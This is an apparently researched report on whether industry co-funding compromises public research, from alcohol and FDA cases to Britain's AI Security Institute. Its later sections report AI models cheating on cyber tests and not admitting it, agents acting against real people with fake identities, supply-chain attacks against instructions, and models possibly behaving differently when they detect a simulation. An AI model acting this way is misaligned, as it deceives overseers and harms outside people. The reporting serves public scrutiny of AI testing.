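The two kinds of funder also leave some of the same kinds of research unfunded. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call is for technical research, so a political scientist who wanted to study how often AI companies overrule their safety staff would probably have no better chance of funding there than at the Alignment Project.

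## What happened when other public research bodies took industry money?

Alcohol companies' money helped ruin a large American heart study, and a sports league's pledge fell through after a critic of the league won a grant. But car makers helped pay for an air-pollution study whose findings went against their interests. Company fees have sped up drug reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but may have reduced safety somewhat.

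These differences depended more on whether funders, or officials hoping to please them, could affect a study before it began than on industry's share of the money.

### The alcohol trial

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, wanted to know whether a daily alcoholic drink protects the heart. Most earlier studies had compared people who already drank moderately with people who didn't, and the two groups differ in wealth, diet and much else. To avoid this problem, the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial would assign half of its 7,800 participants to have one drink a day and the other half to abstain.

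NIH's alcohol institute, the NIAAA, planned to pay $20 million toward a trial. Private donors promised another $67.7 million, or 77% of the total, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018). The donors included Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard, which gave through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that raises private money for the agency. The trial's organisers had set up safeguards against conflicts of interest.

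The damage came before those safeguards could help. PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018) described early and frequent contact between NIH officials and the industry from 2013. The officials told executives that the trial could supply the evidence needed to recommend alcohol as part of a healthy diet, according to *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”*. NIH's investigators concluded that these contacts appeared to "intentionally bias the framing" of the trial towards a health benefit. They also found that staff and outside researchers had skewed the grant review to favour particular scientists, Scientific American reported.

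The trial's design also suited the sponsors. NIH's advisers doubted that the trial could properly address other effects of moderate drinking, such as cancer, according to Healio (2018). If 5% of abstainers developed cancer during the trial and a daily drink raised that risk to 5.25%, there would be about 195 cancers among the 3,900 abstainers and 205 among the 3,900 drinkers. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 60% of the time even if alcohol had no effect. The trial could therefore have found a real benefit for the heart and missed a real harm without anybody falsifying a result.

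The companies may not have needed to ask for any of this, because officials who need a sponsor can work out what it would like to fund. Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, used e-mails between officials, researchers and companies to show that the companies agreed to pay to advance their own interests. *The emperor has no clothes*, a synthesis of research on the alcohol industry, concludes that the search for company money itself biased the trial.

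NIH suspended the trial on 10 May 2018, after 105 people had enrolled, and ended it on 15 June. By then it had spent $4 million of public money and $11.8 million of private money, about $150,000 per participant. MPR News (2018) reported that NIH's director, Francis Collins, doubted the results would be credible enough to influence anyone's decisions.

Press reports had named the companies, but the trial's protocol, *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018), lists only the NIAAA as funder on its title page.

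### The football league's $30 million

In 2012 the National Football League (NFL) pledged $30 million to NIH for brain research. The league described the gift as unrestricted, and its commissioner, Roger Goodell, insisted that NIH would decide how to spend it, according to 6abc's *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study*. The first $12 million went in 2013 to two research groups studying chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a degenerative brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head.

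NIH then awarded a seven-year, $16 million study to a team led from Boston University, whose lead researcher had criticised the NFL. In December 2015 the broadcaster ESPN reported that the NFL had used a veto to avoid paying for the study. The league told Fortune (2015) that it had no veto and had not withdrawn any funding. NIH itself paid for the study.

After an investigation, Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded in May 2016 that the NFL had improperly tried to influence the choice of researchers, but that NIH had protected its review process (*Democratic Committee Investigation Finds NFL Improperly Attempted to Influence NIH*, 2016). They also criticised the Foundation for the NIH, the same charity that handled the alcohol money, for failing as an intermediary. The research agreement barred the league from taking part in the selection, but the foundation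 didn't enforce that rule.

The NFL rejected the allegations. Republicans asked for a review of the Democrats' claims and said the controversy had damaged the reputations of leading brain-injury experts. WGBH (2017) reported that NIH let the agreement expire in August 2017 with $16 million unspent.

NIH got the study it wanted, but it had to spend $16 million that could have gone to other research. An agency with a budget of about $30 billion a year could do that easily, but the US Center, with about $10 million a year, couldn't have. Officials at a small public body might avoid choosing a critic of the funder, and an investigation would then find no veto because the funder never needed one.

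### Car makers and the Six Cities study

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a non-profit in Boston that has studied the effects of air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry have each paid about half of its core budget, roughly $5 million a year each in the late 2010s. The sponsors can suggest subjects, but a committee of outside scientists chooses the studies. A different committee reviews the results, and HEI publishes them whether or not they please a sponsor.

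HEI's best-known test came from a study it hadn't funded. *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (Dockery et al., 1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, it found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the Harvard researchers had promised participants confidentiality and refused to release it.

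Harvard instead asked HEI to organise an independent check. HEI appointed an expert panel and selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Harvard gave the team the data in confidence. The researchers compared the electronic files with the original questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the original calculations, and then tested different statistical models and alternative explanations.

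Krewski and colleagues (2000) put the difference in death rates at 28%, slightly more than the original 26%, and found the link in most of their other analyses too. They also reported some findings that neither side had asked for, such as a stronger link among people with less education. In a second, larger study that they checked, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, which made it harder to attribute the deaths to fine particles alone. The EPA's limits stayed in place.

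The motor industry had helped to pay for a result that supported tighter regulation of its products. This is better evidence of independence than HEI's rules alone, because it shows that the rules worked when a sponsor had something to lose. However, HEI's other sponsor, the EPA, had an interest in that result, so a critic of regulation could have been suspicious of the EPA's influence. The reanalysis also answered a question that Harvard had already posed, so it provides little evidence about whether the motor industry affected the choice of new subjects.

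### Drug companies and the FDA's deadlines

Drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data was over $4 million in 2025, and fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. A company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. The company normally designs and runs the trials, but the FDA can ask for more evidence or reject the application.

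In return for the money, the FDA promised to review drugs faster. It usually aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. The agency negotiates these goals with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the law. Reviews became much faster in the decade after 1992, which helped both patients waiting for good drugs and the companies selling them.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined how the deadlines affected the quality of decisions. Approvals bunched up in the two months before a deadline. In the original figures, the odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those two months as for drugs approved at other times. If companies withdrew 2% of the other drugs, they would withdraw about 10% of the near-deadline drugs. The data were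 limited, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff disputed the classification of some drugs. The researchers corrected some of their data but kept their conclusion, and Carpenter and colleagues found a similar pattern in a fuller analysis in 2012. The pattern could also arise because reviewers approve easy cases early and spend all the available time on drugs with uncertain risks, which might have caused more problems under any timetable.

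Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes were associated with more hospital stays, life-threatening events and deaths. This suggests that deadlines are the immediate cause of these safety problems, whether or not companies have paid for them. The fees still matter because the industry got formal deadlines in exchange for paying them.

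### Do sponsors get better results?

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers, each of which compared a set of company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with a set of unsponsored ones.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval |
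|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The evidence on harms is too uncertain to draw a conclusion either way.

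Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as others on most measures and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* likewise reports that the results of industry-funded studies favour sponsors even after researchers account for other biases in the methods.

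The choice of comparison is part of the explanation. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same one. A drug can beat a placebo in an excellent trial and still be worse than a rival's product. Companies may also get good results partly because they stop developing weak drugs early, so the risk ratios can't be attributed entirely to bias.

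The effect also varies by subject. *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol* (McCambridge and Hartwell, 2014) examined six outcomes and found signs of a funding effect only for strokes. In studies with possible industry funding, drinkers had a 12% lower risk of a first stroke. In the others, they had a 7% higher risk, which could have been due to chance. Later work by the research group that published *The emperor has no clothes* looked at systematic reviews, which combine many studies. Every review with industry connections reported benefits from low doses of alcohol, while the wider literature was mixed. Some of the bias may therefore arise when researchers choose which studies to combine and how to interpret them.

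### Why a missing study is harder to find

Other researchers can check a published result for bias by repeating the experiment, reanalysing the data or comparing the paper with its original plan. A funder's influence over which questions get studied is harder to detect, because the only sign of it is a study that was never done, and there may be innocent reasons for that.

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 articles. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that industry tended to favour products and activities it could sell. Ten surveyed or interviewed researchers. The other seven used internal company documents, which gave the best evidence of companies' intent. They showed companies reshaping whole fields of research to support their legal and policy positions.

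Most fields don't have documents like those released through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of researchers who took alcohol industry money early in their careers, puts the tobacco total at more than 70 million pages. Without a court order, outsiders usually have to infer funders' motives from the pattern of grants. In one study of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% dealt with lack of physical activity and 10% with highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, so a reader who saw only one of the exercise papers would have no reason to object to its topic.

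*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that researchers may not recognise outside influences on their own choice of subject. Asking them about those influences may therefore not help much. The paper also notes that studies disagree about whether commercial ties have skewed university research at all. Influence can spread to researchers who never took the money, for example if they choose a subject because it has become prestigious or has plenty of data.

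A sponsor can change the balance of published findings even if every researcher keeps using the method they believe in. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one study of a product. Half run short trials, which detect its harm 20% of the time, and half run long trials, which detect it 80% of the time, so 50% of the studies find harm. If a company pays the researchers who run short trials to publish twice as many studies, that share falls to 40%.

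### When companies control the data

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies have an extra form of control over research because they hold the data as well as the money. Scientists can buy whisky or measure the air in Ohio without a company's permission, but they often need it to study a social network.

One example is a set of studies of Facebook and the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with academics. The academics who led the studies already had ties to Meta, and the company had to approve every experiment. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission". During the study, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced how much harmful content users saw. The researchers had published their plans in advance, but that didn't protect the studies from a change in the product.

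The same paper compares the statistical standards Meta used in different studies. One election study found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The result was statistically significant before the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes at once, but not afterwards. Meta had accepted much weaker evidence in earlier work on its benefits for well-being. The correction was good practice and isn't by itself a sign of bias, but it is a problem that a company can look strict or lenient depending on which claim it is testing.

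Sometimes the data are wrong. Academics who joined Social Science One, another program with Meta, waited almost two years for the company's data. After writing several papers, they learned that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identifiable political views. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the researchers had no other data to check the dataset against.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from examples and don't measure how common these problems are. They don't want to end cooperation between universities and companies, and their proposals include ethical review and better disclosure of company ties.

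In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could identify the funding of 149, and 77 of those (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. The companies they counted included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, the share was 58%. It rose to 97% when they also counted past jobs and support for graduate study.

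The share of professors with industry funding was 58% among both ethicists and AI professors in general, so companies don't seem to have paid ethicists more often than their colleagues. The researchers didn't measure whether funded professors reached different conclusions, but they did show how hard it would be to assemble a panel of AI experts with no financial ties to the industry.

They also mention a $20 million program on fairness in AI that is a close precedent for the Alignment Project. Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder, paid for it. The NSF said that Amazon would have no part in choosing the grants, but the two sponsors had together chosen fairness as the subject.

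Researchers can depend on companies without taking their money. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) sampled 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language technology. Of these, 87 used at least one model that somebody else had trained, and industry had made nearly all such models. The paper says this isn't proof of capture. Academics may use company models because they are good, and few universities could afford to train their own.

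Disclosure is also weak. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that an article calling for AI policy to rest on more evidence left out the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. The article's publishers later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies.

### What separated the good case from the bad ones

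Industry supplied about half of HEI's core funding, about two-thirds of the FDA's drug budget and 77% of the pledges for the alcohol trial. The share was lowest at HEI, but it would still have been enough to give the car makers leverage under weaker rules.

The timing of the funding seems to have mattered more. NIH officials sought sponsors for the alcohol trial while they were still designing it, so the sponsors' wishes could affect it. The NFL had pledged its money before NIH chose the Boston team but had not paid all of it, so it could still object once it knew who had won. HEI already had its sponsors' support when it took on the Six Cities data. A car maker could have left HEI in protest, but it could not have withheld money from that study alone.

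HEI's team also had access to the raw data, and its sponsors wanted different answers, while the alcohol companies all stood to gain from the same result. Having many sponsors therefore offers little protection if they share an interest.

The FDA's case is more mixed. Its fees are set by law, so a company can't withhold them to punish the agency for rejecting a drug, as it could with a gift. But the industry did gain influence over how much time reviewers have.

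Four cases can't prove which of these features matters most. They also left unusually detailed public records, often because somebody complained. A public body that quietly dropped a subject to please a sponsor would be unlikely to appear in a list like this.

None of them matches AI testing exactly.

| Case | Closest AI arrangement | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol trial | The AI Biosecurity Lab, which secured company support before it had a named director | The lab's first tasks don't include testing its backers' products |
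| NFL pledge | The Alignment Project, whose funders could score proposals | No funder is known to have objected to a grantee |
| Six Cities reanalysis | An institute repeating a developer's own safety tests | HEI's team had the full data, while an institute depends on the access a developer grants |
| FDA fees | Testing a model shortly before its release | Developers pay no fee, and AISI and the US Center can't block a release |

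The FDA is the closest comparison for everyday testing, even without the fees. A developer chooses its launch date, so it can leave an institute two weeks for work that needs six. The institute may then report accurately on everything it tested and still miss a dangerous ability.

AI developers also have leverage that the sponsors in the other cases lacked. When the NFL's money didn't arrive, NIH could still pay for the brain study. Drug companies have to give the FDA their trial data if they want to sell a drug. But AISI can get an unreleased model only from its developer, which is free to refuse.

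## Has co-funding changed what the institutes test or publish?

No public evidence shows that co-funding has softened AISI's findings. Since OpenAI and Anthropic began supporting its grant program, AISI has published several results that embarrassed both companies. The timing of its changes in focus doesn't match the arrival of company money either. The companies have more influence over AISI through their control of access to unreleased models than through funding. AISI reportedly lost access to several of these models in September 2026. In the United States, the White House seems to have done more than any company to limit what the public learns.

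### What influence would look like

If company money had softened AISI's findings, AISI would report fewer or milder problems in its backers' models than in other companies'. If the money had narrowed AISI's agenda, AISI would have dropped subjects that its backers dislike, either after they paid or while it was seeking their funding. If the money had affected publication, AISI would publish reports on its backers' models late or not at all.

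All of these could also happen for innocent reasons. Milder findings could mean the models had become safer, and a minister might have ordered the change of subject. A late report may give a company time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it.

The dates help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic has backed the Alignment Project since July 2025, and OpenAI has backed it since February 2026. Both companies promised credits to the AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026.

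### Findings on the backers' models

In July 2026, AISI reported that all five models it had checked for cheating in cyber tests had tried to cheat, for example by taking a prohibited shortcut. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of test runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI also reported that the models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked.

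A more serious case followed on 4 August. AISI had asked AI agents to break into a simulated network and given them internet access to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents also acted against real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

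The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), which accounted for both OpenAI actions. This gap is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it appears, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

AISI could hardly have kept this incident secret, because it had to notify GitHub, which hosted the software project, and members of the public had already dealt with the agent. AISI had also made mistakes. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and it had set up some tasks so badly that the agent thought there was no permitted solution. AISI published these errors, but it also named the models and gave a count for each. An institute that wanted to protect Anthropic could have dwelt on its own errors and left the models unnamed.

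The next report is better evidence of independence because the events took place in a simulation, where no outsider could have seen them. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had asked it to attack those targets. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. AISI warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

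OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that, in the company's own tests, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office settings. In one large simulation, Astra produced 34 of the more serious warning flags and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's and AISI's results may both be right, since the settings differed. But AISI chose to publicise a setting in which its backer's new model did worse than the old one.

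AISI's result of 1 December is harder to classify, because it is a warning to businesses but also advertises how capable OpenAI's model is. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

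AISI also gave caveats in both directions. It had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than planned, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI thought the models could probably do more than it had shown. Results like these are weak evidence of bias in either direction. Results about misbehaviour and weak safeguards are more useful for detecting bias, because no company wants customers to think its models ignore instructions.

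The titles and summaries of blog posts by the AI Security Institute (AISI) allow a rough comparison between its backers and other companies. Up to late October 2026, they had named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, but none from Google, Meta or xAI. If AISI were shielding its backers, one would expect the reverse. AISI has also tested Google's models, and by May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Gemini, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. But AISI has published much more about its backers than about Google, so readers can't compare them in any detail.

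AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), used the most flattering language about the companies. Its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced AISI's first report on AI trends in December 2025. DSIT acknowledged that testers could get past the safeguards of every system, but added that "huge strides are being made". As evidence, it cited the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules, which had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is a real improvement, but DSIT also wants businesses to adopt AI, so it had a reason to be positive regardless of what the companies had paid.

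### What the published results leave out

Published results can't show what AISI withheld. Readers would see the same three damaging reports whether it had found three serious problems in a company's models and published them all, or found eight and published only three.

AISI doesn't seem to publish a list of its tests, so outsiders can't work out what share of the results becomes public. Some results reach only the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". The team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The newspaper also watched the team extract dangerous biological instructions from another system and agreed, for safety reasons, not to name it. Publishing the details could have helped someone misuse the system, but withholding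 them also spared the developer some bad publicity.

AISI's staff are unlikely to provide the missing information. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, they work under strict non-disclosure agreements, although some voice worries about new systems in private. Such agreements are normal for people who handle unreleased products and security flaws, but they would also keep an employee from telling the public that a manager had shelved a report.

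### Who sees a report first, and who can stop it

No public document seems to set out whether a developer may review AISI's report on its model, correct it or ask for a delay. The best clue is the August incident, when AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August, one day before publication, according to OpenAI's account of the tests. A day is enough to point out a factual error but not to negotiate the substance of a long report. But this was an emergency, and in routine testing the developer usually hears about problems much earlier because it has to fix them.

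In April, AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. It took longer with GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before the model's release on 3 September but didn't report on until 28 September. The results seem to have appeared first in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document OpenAI issued with the model, so for 25 days readers had to rely on the tested company's account. If OpenAI had already disclosed the main results, readers can't have missed much during the delay. Two reports aren't enough to establish a normal delay, and AISI may have needed the extra weeks to analyse the attacks.

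Ministers also influence what AISI publishes. In late November 2026, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it described this view as highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, and then asked AISI to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The warning about the whole industry must have been unwelcome to the companies that support AISI's programs, but it became public because Burnham wanted it to. After the August incident, by contrast, AISI declined interviews with Scientific American and the government didn't make its staff available.

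The United States offers a clearer example of government control. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped the US Center from publishing its model assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By November, officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The center had no permanent leader and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

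Critics told the Associated Press that the center might now mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. That could happen even without company money, since an administration that wants American AI firms to succeed may protect them without being asked. The White House replied that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and would ensure continued American leadership, but it didn't answer the news agency's specific questions.

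One of the center's findings still reached the public around 23 July, weeks after the halt, when AISI published the two bodies' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to the assessment, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber skills. The two bodies had jointly published tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI in November and December 2024. The move from testing American models to testing a Chinese one suits American companies, but it also suits the White House, and three joint reports are too few to establish that there is a policy.

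The American record makes company money look less important to whether an institute publishes. The US Center stopped publishing, although its only known cash support from tested firms is the consortium's small fees. AISI kept publishing while leading a program that has millions of pounds from such firms.

### Did AISI's focus change when the money arrived?

AISI's best-known change of focus came five and a half months before the Alignment Project opened. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

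| Date | Change at AISI | Company money or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Opens its first grants, for research on wider risks to society | None announced |
| February 2025 | New name, new team on criminal misuse, no focus on bias or free speech | Government signs an agreement with Anthropic on the same day |
| May 2025 | Publishes its research agenda | None announced |
| July 2025 | Opens the Alignment Project | Anthropic and AWS join as backers |
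| December 2025 | Publishes its first report on AI trends | Research agreement with Google DeepMind |
| February 2026 | Announces sixty alignment grants | OpenAI and Microsoft join as backers |
| May 2026 | Publishes a report on overseeing AI systems | Partnership with Microsoft |
| October 2026 | Sets out its view of best practice for AI developers | OpenAI and Anthropic promise credits to the Biosecurity Lab |

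The grants can't have caused the renaming unless AISI was already discussing them at the time. Kyle gave a different reason in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that AISI's staff were scientists and should not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* noted that he spoke days after Britain and the United States refused to sign an agreement on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. Politics is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as company influence.

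The agreement with Anthropic on the same day complicates this, as does Kyle's remark that AISI's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with leading developers. But the government's Sovereign AI unit, not AISI, negotiated the deal, which concerned the use of AI in public services and the economy. Anthropic also had no obvious reason to want AISI to study cyber-attacks and chemical weapons instead of bias, since AISI tests Anthropic's models for those dangers.

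The renaming may also have changed less than the announcement suggested. Kyle said the work "won't change", according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. AISI's blog posts mostly support these claims. No post from the year before the renaming has a title about bias. In the year and a half after the renaming, AISI published on whether chatbots mislead voters, whether AI systems admit to being AI, and why they flatter their users. Some of these subjects are awkward for companies that sell chatbots.

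AISI's interest in alignment also predates the companies' support. In August 2024 it announced a series of projects on how developers could argue that a very capable system would stay under human control, and in March 2025 it set out its approach to preventing loss of control. Company money has probably let AISI fund more of this work than it could have alone.

If AISI never took up a subject, there is no date to compare with the start of co-funding. AISI has examined some of the companies' technical practices, such as the internal systems they use to monitor their own models, but none of the blog titles concerns whether companies keep their safety promises or overrule their safety staff. This gap already existed in 2024, before any company had joined the Alignment Project, so co-funding can't explain how it began, though it might help explain why it has lasted. MPs have since heard from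 former employees of AI companies about commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns, so people were willing to talk about the subject.

### Model access as leverage

OpenAI's £5.6 million grant equals about 9% of AISI's £60 million core budget for one year, or less than 5% a year if spread over two years. The money goes to outside researchers. If OpenAI had withdrawn it, fewer of them would have received grants, but AISI would have kept its testers. At list price, the credits for the Biosecurity Lab are worth more than three years of AISI's core budget, but they go to a different body.

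OpenAI could do much more damage by refusing AISI access to its models before release. AISI might then be able to test only the public version, with its filters on. As a "trusted testing partner", AISI can turn those filters off, which it must do to find out what a model can do when someone gets past them. The tests behind the reports of August, September and December 2026 all depended on permission to turn the filters off.

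*Safety first?*, a critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it requested to their latest models before release. Developers that cooperate can still set limits. AISI had no direct access to the models' weights or training data when the Alignment Project opened, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*.

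It can be hard to tell why a company has stopped giving an institute access. On 1 September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although it had shared the model with American testers. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Four weeks earlier, AISI had reported that Mythos 5 was behind 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Those facts alone might suggest that Anthropic was punishing AISI for the report.

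The other evidence suggests that the US government has influenced which models AISI can test. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, told the MP Liam Byrne that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them abroad until American officials had tested them. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro when it published its article.

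The White House had already shown that it would use this power. In June, American officials said there was "zero chance" of exempting Britain from limits on Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026). The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in July that Britain could lose such technology at the whim of its partners (*Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*). Access returned in October after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*.

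AISI doesn't seem to have softened its reports to get access back. It published the results on GPT-6 Astra six days after OpenAI and Anthropic released the disputed models. On 23 October it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted its attack.

Refusing access can also hurt a company. Newspapers reported Anthropic's refusal within days, and a developer that wants customers to trust its safety claims benefits when a respected government body tests its models. A company could apply less visible pressure, for example by supplying the model a week late or supplying an earlier version. It could then truthfully say that AISI had tested its model, and AISI would have less to report.

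### Partnerships and job moves

AISI also does research with the companies it tests. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to test models for dangerous abilities, test safeguards, and study how society can withstand AI risks. These agreements bring a company closer to AISI's methods than a grant to a university does. Microsoft's engineers might suggest which safeguards to test or how long the testers should try to break them. Their advice could improve the tests, but it could also steer the testers away from a weakness that Microsoft would find expensive to fix.

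Joint research can reveal weaknesses in a company's own products. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported that attackers might be able to corrupt a model through its training data more easily than researchers had believed. That problem affects Anthropic's models, but it also affects every other developer's, so the result gave Anthropic's competitors no advantage.

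People also move between government and the companies. Matt Clifford advised prime ministers Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer and wrote the government's AI action plan. About a year after leaving Downing Street, he joined Anthropic to lead its dealings with governments outside North America. At the time, he still chaired ARIA, the research agency that backs the Alignment Project.

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, planned to take a job at Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could remain chair if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, according to the science minister's letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026). Anthropic announced the job on 2 September, and Clifford decided on 6 September to give up the chair. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford said he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work,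 according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026). He was to stay until 6 November, and ARIA could not agree to any partnership with Anthropic in the meantime.

Tom Brake, a former MP who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, objected that inside knowledge of government AI policy gives a company a huge advantage, according to Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*, a Greek news report. Tom Darling (2026) wrote in openDemocracy, in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, that British start-ups would now have to compete with a well-connected lobbyist who was meant to be their champion. Clifford said that companies and governments would make the most important decisions about AI together, and that his job at Anthropic was to make it a real partner to countries that want a say in how the technology develops.

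Clifford didn't run AISI's tests, and there is no evidence that he affected any of its reports. But Anthropic hired someone who knows how ministers make decisions about AI, and he could be more useful to it than a say in a few research grants. Other officials might also be offered similar jobs, and could be reluctant to annoy a possible employer. Sunak, who created AISI, has since taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne has joined OpenAI.

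### Critics and defenders

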